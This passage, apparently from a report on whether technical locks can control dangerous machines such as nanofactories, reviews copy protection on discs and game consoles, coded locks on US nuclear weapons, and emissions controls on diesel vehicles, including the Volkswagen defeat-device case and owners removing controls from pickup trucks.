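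Even a BOBE-strong player can't protect a film, because one owner who pays K can make an unlocked copy that plays on any computer. People can also get copies without breaking the lock. A film may leak before anyone encrypts it, and in 2002 a subscriber could record and share television programmes with a video card costing about $100.

Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to goods that companies sell to thousands or millions of strangers, and set aside military and industrial secrets. The argument also depends on how easily copies spread. If people share only within isolated groups of friends, even a BOBE-weak ("break once, break everywhere") system works very well. Courts can slow sharing too, as they did when they shut down Napster, a music-sharing service whose central index made it an easy target.

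They also warned sellers that stronger protection could reduce sales, because a locked song is worth less to a customer than an unrestricted free copy. The music business came to agree, and in 2009 Apple removed copy protection from the songs it sold, though film studios still use it on their films.

### Revoked keys and forced updates

The engineers behind AACS expected keys to leak, so they built in a way to revoke them. Each licensed player has its own set of keys, which it uses with a block of data on each disc to compute the key to the film. After a leak, the licensing body changes the block on new discs so the leaked keys no longer work. Honest owners of the same player then need an update before they can watch the new discs.

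The licensing body used this power in spring 2007, but somebody published the replacement key in May, at about the time the first discs that needed it reached the shops. Revocation also doesn't protect discs already sold. When lawyers demanded that websites remove the earlier key, angry internet users copied it to many more sites.

Console makers rely on software updates to fix cracked copy protection, and they can refuse online play to anyone who doesn't install them. In 2010, Sony used an update to block a commercially sold crack for the PlayStation 3. That December, the group Fail0verflow announced a deeper crack, which Sony could hardly fix without making existing games unplayable, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

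The method has worked well on Nintendo's Switch 2. In October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid announced what he believed was the console's first break of this kind, which he made with the help of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that the break required a particular game, which soon disappeared from Nintendo's shop, and that its effect ended whenever the owner turned the console off. *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) notes that it couldn't run copied games. Another modder found that an update on 10 November had closed the flaw. Nintendo had not publicly acknowledged the break when Doolan first reported it.

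A rough measure of such a system is the share of time for which no public break works on the latest version. If a version holds for h days on average and a repair takes r days, the share is

h/(h + r).

The Switch 2's protection held for 504 days and the repair took 19, so it was secure 96% of the time. The PlayStation 5 is doing much worse. *PS5 снова взломали* ("PS5 hacked again") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its newest software lasted less than three weeks, although the break did not yet let people extract protected game files. If a console's software held for 20 days each time and repairs still took 19, it would be secure only 51% of the time. Consoles whose owners refuse the update also remain permanently crackable.

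Hackers seem to be breaking console protections faster. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) reports that hackers used to need months to find each new flaw and could usually break into only consoles with outdated software. A break released in autumn 2026 worked on a software version from that July. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants are responsible but says he is guessing. Codex's part in the Switch 2 break makes his guess more plausible. If AI can cut the search to hours, h will approach zero, and the consoles of a manufacturer that takes weeks to issue a repair will have an unrepaired flaw most of the time.

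### Why the Xbox One lasted 12 years

Microsoft's Xbox One is the best evidence that copy protection can work on a device in the customer's hands. In his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. He claimed that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4, after almost six years on sale, had ended the trend. He was right about the Xbox One but wrong about the PlayStation 4, since hackers had published ways to break the protection on its older software by early 2018.

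Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist attacks by its own owner. The console doesn't trust data from its hard drive or even its working memory. Microsoft protects each layer of software separately and changes the keys between versions. *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) reports that an attacker who breaks one version therefore still can't decrypt or run later updates and games. The exception is a tiny start-up program fixed permanently in the main chip. Nobody can rewrite it, which prevents tampering but also prevents Microsoft from repairing it.

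The researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke that program and presented the result in 2026. His method works only on the 2013 model and requires difficult hardware modifications, so Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) says ordinary owners are unlikely to try it. Microsoft came close to making what Biddle and colleagues call a BOBE-strong console, because each owner must still repeat most of the work even though the break is public and permanent.

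Attackers also had less reason to try. Microsoft gave owners a developer mode for running their own programs, and course slides from the University of Waterloo suggest such compromises as a way to delay hacking. Microsoft sold many of its Xbox games for ordinary PCs too, so a pirate could often get the same game from a less protected machine.

*Playstation 3 Hacking* makes a similar argument about Sony. The PlayStation 3 at first let owners install Linux, a free operating system. Sony dropped the feature from new models in September 2009 and disabled it on older ones in April 2010, through an update that owners had to install to keep using online services. Two serious breaks in the console's security followed in 2010. The hacking group fail0verflow said it was motivated by the removal, and the blog post even argues that the console might never have been cracked if Sony had kept Linux.

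Several readers of the post strongly disagreed, arguing that most console hackers want pirated games and use hobby programming as cover. One said he had done this with a hack of his own. Others pointed out that a 2006 attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive was useful only for playing copied discs. The post's claim that piracy was never the motive is clearly too strong. Still, the two consoles in the table that went longest without being hacked both gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own programs. Both also had unusually strong designs, so nobody can say how much each factor delayed the hacks.

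### Making it illegal to break the lock

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to get past a technical lock on a copyrighted work, as Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* explains. A person who breaks the lock on her own console can therefore violate the law without copying any games. The section also bans trade in tools for breaking such locks. Anyone who deliberately violates the section for profit risks up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

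Enforcement has done little against free programs. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003, and the body that licenses DVD encryption dropped its case over DeCSS in January 2004, when the program was already widely available. Enforcement has worked much better against businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after courts ruled against it, and in 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product. In 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser to 40 months in prison for his part in a business that sold devices for bypassing copy protection on Nintendo consoles.

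Supporters can fairly say that the law is meant to keep easy lock-breaking tools out of the shops. Few people can break a lock themselves, so this deters much of the public even if experts carry on. Biddle and colleagues, who were pessimistic about the locks, called legal action the most powerful challenge to copying networks. Hawking adds that the income from exclusive games is presumably built into console prices and game budgets. But it is hard to measure how much section 1201 has reduced copying, because cheap streaming arrived in the same period and gave people another reason to stop.

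Security researchers object that the law can punish people who find flaws. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face legal action over a paper on weaknesses in its music protection. He withdrew the paper from a conference but presented it later that year. That summer the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who was in Las Vegas to speak about the protection on electronic books. A jury acquitted his employer in 2002. If researchers fear prosecution, manufacturers may learn of a flaw only after criminals have used it.

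Repairers complain that a copyright law now limits who may fix a machine. Nathan Proctor, who leads a right-to-repair campaign at the consumer group US PIRG, told TechNation that makers of products "from tablets to tractors" use it to stop owners from repairing them.

Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions from the ban every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The current rule took effect on 28 October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It followed a recommendation to adopt more than two dozen proposed exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The next rule is due in autumn 2027.

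Owners may break the locks on smartphones, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers to run software they choose. They may also break locks to repair many devices they lawfully own, including medical equipment, whose makers opposed the exemption. MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research* (2024) reports that one of three new exemptions covers commercial kitchen machines. Good-faith security research has had an exemption since 2016, but the US Copyright Office refused a separate one for research on AI systems. Game console owners may break the lock only to repair or replace the disc drive, and must then restore the lock.

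The exemptions cover breaking a lock but not selling the tools to do it, so a hospital technician may legally bypass the lock on a scanner, but a company that sold the technician the means could still be breaking the law. The exemptions also lapse unless the Librarian renews them. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a Copyright Office official told reporters that the office invites Congress to consider permanent exemptions. Laws that forbid people to disable controls on 3D printers raise the same questions about research and repair.

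### From films to dangerous machines

A leaked film costs a studio money, but a new film or game earns much of its income early, so a lock that delays copying for a year can often protect much of that income. A lock on a machine that can make weapons has to hold for as long as the machine exists. The Xbox One's protection held for twelve years, which was a great success for a game console but would be a short time for a control on a nanofactory.

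A nanofactory is in one respect easier to protect than a film. An unlocked film plays on any computer, but a stolen weapon design is useless on a nanofactory that still checks signatures. If every factory had its own keys and required a separate, difficult crack, as the 2013 Xbox One does, most people could not use the design. This advantage disappears if an unlocked factory can copy itself.

The other large difference is that a disc player has to work offline, whereas a regulator could require a dangerous machine to stay online, as Phoenix and Treder proposed. That would make revocation much faster than it was for AACS. Console makers have tried a mild version. In 2009 Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from its online service, although their owners could still play offline. In 2013 Microsoft announced that the Xbox One would have to connect to the internet once every 24 hours, but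 abandoned the plan within weeks because customers were furious. People might accept more inconvenience from a machine that could build weapons, but a continuous connection is a much greater demand than a daily check.

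## Electronic locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The people who guard, load or fly the weapon don't normally have that code. The United States began fitting these locks around 1962. The PAL is the strongest public example of a technical control because there is no public record of anyone defeating a modern one, though very few people have had a chance to attack one.

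### Why the United States adopted them

In the 1950s NATO had too few troops to stop a Soviet tank army in West Germany, so it planned to use nuclear weapons. The United States supplied them and placed some on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) reports that Agnew found German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs and a young American soldier guarding them. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

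The committee also questioned whether the United States had, in legal terms, "lost possession" of the weapons on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*.

Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the technical answer to a briefing Agnew received earlier in 1960. Engineers at Sandia, a laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, told him about a switch that closed only when it received a particular coded signal. They had invented it to prevent accidents, but after his trip Agnew saw that it could also keep the weapons under American control.

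On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Congress was to provide about $23 million. In a memorandum attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

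- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops. He did not think it could fully protect against seizure until engineers developed weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

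In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) argues that the main worry behind the locks was physical capture, either by an ally or by a Soviet army overrunning the front line. Films such as *Dr. Strangelove* have encouraged the idea that the locks were a precaution against mad American generals. Wiesner's list does include American troops, and there were grounds for concern about their commanders. General Horace Wade later said he used to worry that Thomas Power, his superior at Strategic Air Command, "was not stable". But Power ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and Kennedy's order dealt with weapons assigned to NATO, so Bellovin seems to be right about the main purpose.

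### How the locks work in outline

The designs are secret, but published histories agree on the general principles. One principle is that headquarters keeps the code and releases it only when it wants the weapon ready for use. A thief who steals a nuclear weapon therefore doesn't get the code with it, unlike the owner of a DVD player, which has to contain the secret that unlocks the film. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists as a security criterion that nobody should be able to learn how to arm a weapon by taking its lock apart.

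Another principle is to allow only a few tries. If a code has N possible values and the lock accepts m guesses, a person guessing at random succeeds with probability

m/N.

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three digits and so 1,000 combinations. Somebody trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in under three hours. The most recent type takes 12 digits, which gives a trillion combinations, and it limits the number of tries. The actual limit is secret, but if it were ten, the chance of guessing the code would be one in 100 billion. Without a limit, a machine that could test a million codes a second would get through them all in less than 12 days.

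Attackers might also try to bypass the lock without the code. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Peter Stein and Peter Feaver describe how scientists at the Livermore laboratory set out in 1961 to make the weapon unusable if anybody tampered with it, rather than build an indestructible lock, and had shown by 1964 that this could work. In later PALs, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass disables the weapon permanently, and it has to go back to the factory. This is the strictest form of tamper response, and it suits a nuclear weapon much better than a household machine because a government would rather have a bomb disabled than let a thief use it.

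Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. That applies only to the later models. Bellovin writes that bypassing early PALs was difficult but possible, and that it doesn't appear to be possible with the newest ones. In 1981, nearly 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the PALs were still the older mechanical combination locks.

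### Always and never

Weapon designers have to meet what they call the always/never requirement. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. These demands conflict because anything that stops a thief can also stop a soldier with a lawful order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cited this conflict in arguing against the locks: "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness."

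The conflict is clearest in how codes are stored. Suppose headquarters keeps copies of a code in k places. An enemy attack would destroy each place with probability d, and each place would leak the code with probability ℓ. If these events are independent, the chance of losing every copy is d^k and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − ℓ)^k. The results below use invented values of 50% for d and 1% for ℓ.

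| Places holding the code | Chance that an attack destroys every copy | Chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

Splitting a single copy of the code between two people in different places, so that neither can use it alone, cuts the chance of a leak to 0.01%. But it raises the chance of losing the code from 50% to 75%, since the code is lost if the attack reaches either person.

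The choice between always and never also comes up in daily routine. Stevens, who spent much of his career on weapon safety at Sandia, describes bombs that the Air Force kept ready for NATO on ageing F-4 aircraft. The bombs had new safety devices, separate from the PAL, but the aircraft could not send one of these devices its signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as possible. The Air Force instead decided to do without that device, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two main protections against accidental detonation. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted by Burr, thought that control of the most destructive American weapons had leaned "much more strongly toward always" for decades.

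### Resistance in the armed forces

Sandia's engineers first called their device a Prescribed Action Link. The armed services insisted on changing "Prescribed" to "Permissive", which sounded less accusatory. Some official studies in 1961 and 1962 concluded that guards and fences were enough without locks. According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), senior generals disliked Kennedy, thought him too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

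They also feared that a faulty lock would leave them with a weapon they couldn't use in a war. Wiesner had assured Kennedy that the equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, but Stevens records that the batteries and chargers for the first PALs soon caused problems, and that some of the troops who had to use them were extremely resentful. The generals eventually accepted the locks because PALs let them station weapons close to the front line without the Soviet army being able to use them if it broke through and captured them.

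Installation was still slow. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey were close to war, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region had no PALs. It took another two years to finish fitting them. The navy's missile submarines had no comparable coded control until about 1997.

### The eight zeros and the sleeping crews

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials chose to wait for a feasibility study before deciding whether to lock the missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s according to the National Park Service, later said that the missiles had an unlock code in his day and that it was 00000000.

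The Pentagon denied this to the House Armed Services Committee, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman (quoted in Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force manuals. One from June 1973 states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the order to fire.

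Blair's evidence is much more detailed than the denial, and he was probably right about the zeros. But the 1977 history confirms that until then the code was in the same room as the crew, so eight random digits would have protected the missiles no better than eight zeros. Bellovin adds that the story has little to do with PALs. A PAL is part of the weapon itself, while the Minuteman code controlled the launch of the missile.

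Until 1977 the main protection was the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls. Two launch officers had to turn separate keys, several metres apart, at almost the same moment. Bellovin writes that, from what he has read, every launch officer independently worked out how one person could turn both keys. "Every" may be an exaggeration, but the officers worked 24-hour shifts and had little else to think about. Blair says that one officer often slept while the other kept watch, which was against the rules, and that commanders ignored the practice.

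Bellovin credits the real codes to Blair's warnings to Congress, but according to the official history, the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep on duty, so it needed a technical control to replace the second officer's watch. Crews still made mistakes. In July 2008, three officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while holding classified launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they lost their certification and part of their pay for two months, and that the Air Force disciplined six other officers.

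### Does "no known defeat" mean unbreakable?

A clean record is only as informative as the number of attempts behind it. Suppose n independent attackers have tried a lock and all have failed. The highest success rate q that is still reasonably compatible with that record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

After 100 failures, q could still be about 3%, and after ten it could be 26%. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, so there are no known hostile attempts on the locks, and the public record puts no limit on q. The Xbox One's record is stronger evidence in this narrow sense, because the console had tens of millions of owners and its protections lasted 12 years.

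The controls may have been tested in secret. Stevens's history lists Sandia specialists in "adversary simulation" between 1961 and 1981, whose job was presumably to attack the controls as an enemy would. Stein and Feaver's confident statement may rest on such work, but the results are classified, and a successful attack would be too. Bellovin, who has studied PALs for years without a security clearance, admitted in 2004 that he still knew nothing definite about how they worked.

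The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, which suggests that the locks don't depend on keeping the design from a capable rival. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". Official descriptions of the locks are more cautious than their popular reputation. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "supplements to the administrative controls". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes them as delaying deliberate unauthorised acts, and lists procedures, security and safety rules alongside the hardware. A modern PAL is very probably hard to defeat, but there isn't enough public evidence to put a figure on how hard, and the people responsible for the weapons don't rely on the lock alone.

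### What guards and small numbers add

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes PALs as a way to keep weapons safe in transit and storage, where soldiers are also guarding them. An attacker therefore has to both seize a weapon and defeat its lock. If the chance of seizing a weapon and keeping it long enough to work on were one in a thousand, and the chance of then defeating the lock were one in ten, the chance of doing both would be one in ten thousand. An attacker who already owned the weapon and could work on it in private would succeed one time in ten.

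Guards also reduce the time the lock has to hold. The United States has a few thousand warheads and counts them, so it should soon notice a theft and launch a very large search. A lock that would take a month to defeat is good enough if the search takes a week. Because there are few weapons, few people can attack the locks, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. Even a published method would be useful only to someone who had a weapon, so one break could not spread as DeCSS did.

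The guarding has also had failures. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, Kristensen (2005) describes American units in the early 1990s that received too many inexperienced officers and soldiers, and whose commanders were mostly new to that level of command. These units were responsible for the weapons that had prompted Kennedy's order 30 years earlier.

Guards and locks do little good if the order itself is false. War on the Rocks distinguishes authority, the legal right to order a nuclear strike, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. A PAL controls only ability, and it will accept a correct code from anyone. Separate codes prove that an order comes from the president, but presidents have lost possession of them. Jimmy Carter's once went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after a gunman shot him in 1981. Blair told Burr that two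 members of a Minuteman crew could have composed a valid launch order for the entire missile force. If he was right, an insider could have got past the controls by social engineering, because other crews would have obeyed what looked like a genuine order.

A PAL also can't stop a government from building its own bomb, which is how every new nuclear power has gone around American controls. But such a lock can make possessing a weapon less useful. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. It had other reasons to agree, including money and security assurances, so its decision is little evidence of how long the Soviet locks would have held.

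Governments could supplement the guards with two-person rules and regular counts of output at the plants that would make Craver's nanoblocks. They could not do the same for the household factories that Phoenix and Treder proposed, one in every home, even if each factory's lock were as good as a PAL.

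## Emissions controls on cars and trucks

Governments can inspect household machines, though they can't guard them. Pollution controls on diesel vehicles show how well inspection works, because the law has required them for decades and ordinary people own the vehicles. Both a manufacturer and vehicle owners have defeated these controls on a large scale. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat in the official test, and American truck owners have paid tuning firms to disable the controls on hundreds of thousands of pickups.

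### The limit, the hardware and the test

The main pollutants in both cases are nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the national limits. The limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. According to the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s.

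A diesel vehicle needs several devices to get that low. One sends part of the exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms. A filter catches soot. A catalyst removes most of the remaining NOx, in some models using a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid, which the driver has to refill. Software in the engine's computer runs these devices, and a diagnostic system monitors them and turns on a warning light when something fails. The light is also a simple form of tamper evidence. The equipment costs money to build and maintain, so manufacturers and owners have a reason to weaken it.

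A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model. In the main test, a driver in a laboratory runs the car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. Because the pattern is fixed, regulators can compare cars, but the manufacturer also knows exactly what the car will have to do.

American law forbids "defeat devices". For a manufacturer, the term means a design feature that makes the emissions controls less effective in conditions expected in normal driving. Some such features are allowed, for example to protect the engine from damage, but the manufacturer has to disclose them when it applies for the certificate. For companies that sell parts to vehicle owners, a defeat device is a part with "a principal effect" of bypassing or disabling the controls, if the seller knows or should know its purpose. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable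 the controls on a vehicle.

### Volkswagen's software

In 2008, Volkswagen began selling cars in the United States with software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, as the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* puts the number of these cars in the United States at roughly 482,000, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

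Volkswagen's emissions hardware worked, and the software did what the company's engineers intended, so nobody had to crack the controls. The company obtained genuine certificates by deceiving the office that issued them, which makes this a case of social engineering by the control's own maker.

Regulators had reason to expect cheating on emissions tests, because in 1998 the US government accused seven makers of truck engines of programming about 1.3 million engines to pollute more on the motorway than in the test. The settlement led to emissions standards for trucks in actual use (Kappanna, 2015, *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*). Engineers developed portable equipment to check on the road whether trucks met those standards, but regulators still tested passenger cars mainly in the laboratory.

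### Three cars on the road

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that European diesels emitted too much NOx on the road. American limits were stricter, so it hoped to show European legislators that a clean diesel was feasible, according to a timeline by the West Virginia University laboratory that did the study (CAFEE 2019). The study was cheap, with a proposed budget of about $193,662 and an actual award of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues 2016).

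*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests the team ran with its funding. In spring 2013 the team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens (cars A and B in the study) and a BMW (car C). They drove the cars on five Californian routes, including city streets, motorways and a mountain road, and took one car almost 4,000 km on a trip between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars also went through the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory.

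| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | no test by the team | within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain road |

Car A emitted between 30 and 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as it did in the laboratory. The team had scanned all three cars for fault codes beforehand and found none. A cold engine couldn't explain the difference either, because the road tests began with the engine warm, when emissions should be lower. Car B, however, met the limit on flat stretches of motorway when its cruise control held it at 120 km/h.

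Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Later that year, ICCT (2014) combined their results with European measurements, covering 15 cars and 97 trips in total, and found that average NOx emissions were about seven times the European limit. By then there was good evidence that the laboratory test was a poor guide to diesel pollution, but the evidence did not show how much of the gap between laboratory and road emissions was deliberate.

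### The confession and the penalties

Volkswagen put off explaining the excess emissions for nearly 16 months after the university delivered its report in May 2014. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it announced a voluntary recall. California's regulator, CARB, tested recalled cars and found that they still emitted too much. The authorities then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, announced in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

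Volkswagen's confession was still incomplete. In November the EPA accused the company of using defeat devices in certain larger cars from model years 2014 to 2016. According to the EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), company officials conceded 17 days later that the problem went back to model year 2009. The deception had lasted about five years before anyone measured it and seven before Volkswagen admitted it.

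Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. It also had to buy back or repair the cars. The $4.3 billion in penalties alone comes to about $9,000 for each of the 482,000 smaller cars. Suppose cheating saved the company $300 a car, an invented but plausible figure. It would then have made financial sense only if the chance of being caught was below about 3%. Volkswagen's managers may never have made this calculation, but before 2013 they had little reason to think the chance was higher than that.

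### Why the road test worked

Regulators had tested the emissions controls under conditions that Volkswagen knew in advance, while the university measured exhaust emissions in ordinary driving. The clean fault scan did not show that the controls were working properly, because the cars' diagnostic software also came from Volkswagen. Phoenix and Treder proposed nanofactories that report on their own condition, which would have the same weakness if the manufacturer were dishonest.

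But the break-once problem works in the inspectors' favour here, because a cheating manufacturer has to put the same software in every car of a model. Two cars were therefore enough to expose cheating in hundreds of thousands.

Regulators changed their methods afterwards. The EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The European Union has required road tests of new car models since September 2017. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes the university laboratory's later tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesels on rollers and on the road. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to deceive regulators about its diesels.

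Hills, traffic and temperature all affect emissions on the road, so car C's bad result on the mountain road doesn't prove that its maker cheated. The university could show that something was wrong, but it took regulators with the power to withhold a certificate to find out why. Road measurement suits pollution unusually well because a dirty car emits NOx whenever it runs, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. But a nanofactory that made one forbidden weapon might leave nothing comparable to measure.

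### Owners who remove the controls

Owners disable emissions controls for different reasons than manufacturers do. Some want more power or better fuel economy, and others want to avoid the cost and delay of maintaining the controls. In what the trade calls a "delete", a shop or owner removes the emissions hardware and installs software that lets the engine run without it and keeps the warning light off. An inspector who relies on the diagnostic system may therefore see nothing wrong. In EPA tests, deleted diesel pickups emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as intact ones.

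In its 2020 report, the EPA estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from 557,478 heavier diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of such trucks with certified controls. The EPA expected the altered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx over their lifetimes, as much as 9.7 million intact trucks would emit. Removing the controls from one truck of the newest type was equivalent to adding about 34 intact trucks to the road.

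EPA investigators identified these vehicles from the sales records of companies that made or sold the delete software, not by inspecting trucks. They could count each sale as one truck because the sellers usually locked each copy to a single vehicle. The sellers' own copy protection also limited the break-once problem, since owners had to pay for a copy instead of downloading it free.

The records confirmed 352,109 deleted trucks. The EPA reached the higher total by estimating the sales its records had missed. Where it had only a distributor's figures, it assumed they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other shops sold the product. At 50%, 1,000 recorded sales would become 2,000. These percentages are rough guesses, and the sales estimated from them make up more than a third of the total.

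The count leaves out a good deal, however. The EPA had no sales data for 12 of the 57 products it had identified, and it excluded trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware working. It also stressed that the figures covered only products in its investigations, not all tampering in the country. The true number of deleted pickups could well be higher than 557,478, but the confirmed trucks alone make up 9% of those with certified controls.

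The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America* quotes Drew Kodjak, the ICCT's executive director, calling the tampering "far more alarming and widespread than the Volkswagen scandal". It is certainly harder to police, because each discovery exposes only one truck, whereas one Volkswagen could expose a whole model. Roadside testing would still show where the problem is worst. If 15% of trucks have had their emissions controls deleted, a test of ten trucks has about an 80% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80). ICCT (2020) argues that more real-world emissions data could show how much tampering occurs and whether there are unidentified defeat devices.

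### When the law behind the control is relaxed

Federal officials concentrated on the suppliers, for much the same reason that Lessig preferred to regulate manufacturers. In the few years up to late 2020, the EPA resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. The penalties were often small for the size of the business. Rudy's Performance Parts and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, agreed to a $7 million civil penalty over more than 250,000 devices, according to the EPA, and criminal fines added $3 million. The total was about $40 a device, when the maximum civil penalty alone was $4,819 a device. Barry Pierce, a seller in Idaho, and his businesses were together fined $1 million, although one of the businesses had taken in $14 million in under two years. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that Pierce also received four months in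 prison.

The prison sentences rested on a disputed reading of the law. The part of the Clean Air Act that covers vehicles sets only civil penalties for tampering. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) points out that the government held for decades that modifying emissions systems was not a crime. Prosecutors later applied another section of the Act, on monitoring devices, to the diagnostic systems in vehicles.

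Tracy Coiteux, who ran a repair business in Washington State with her husband, challenged this approach after a jury convicted her in May 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) ruled the charges were proper. She received four years of probation and a $10,000 fine, then appealed. Her lawyers argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain a diagnostic system, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*.

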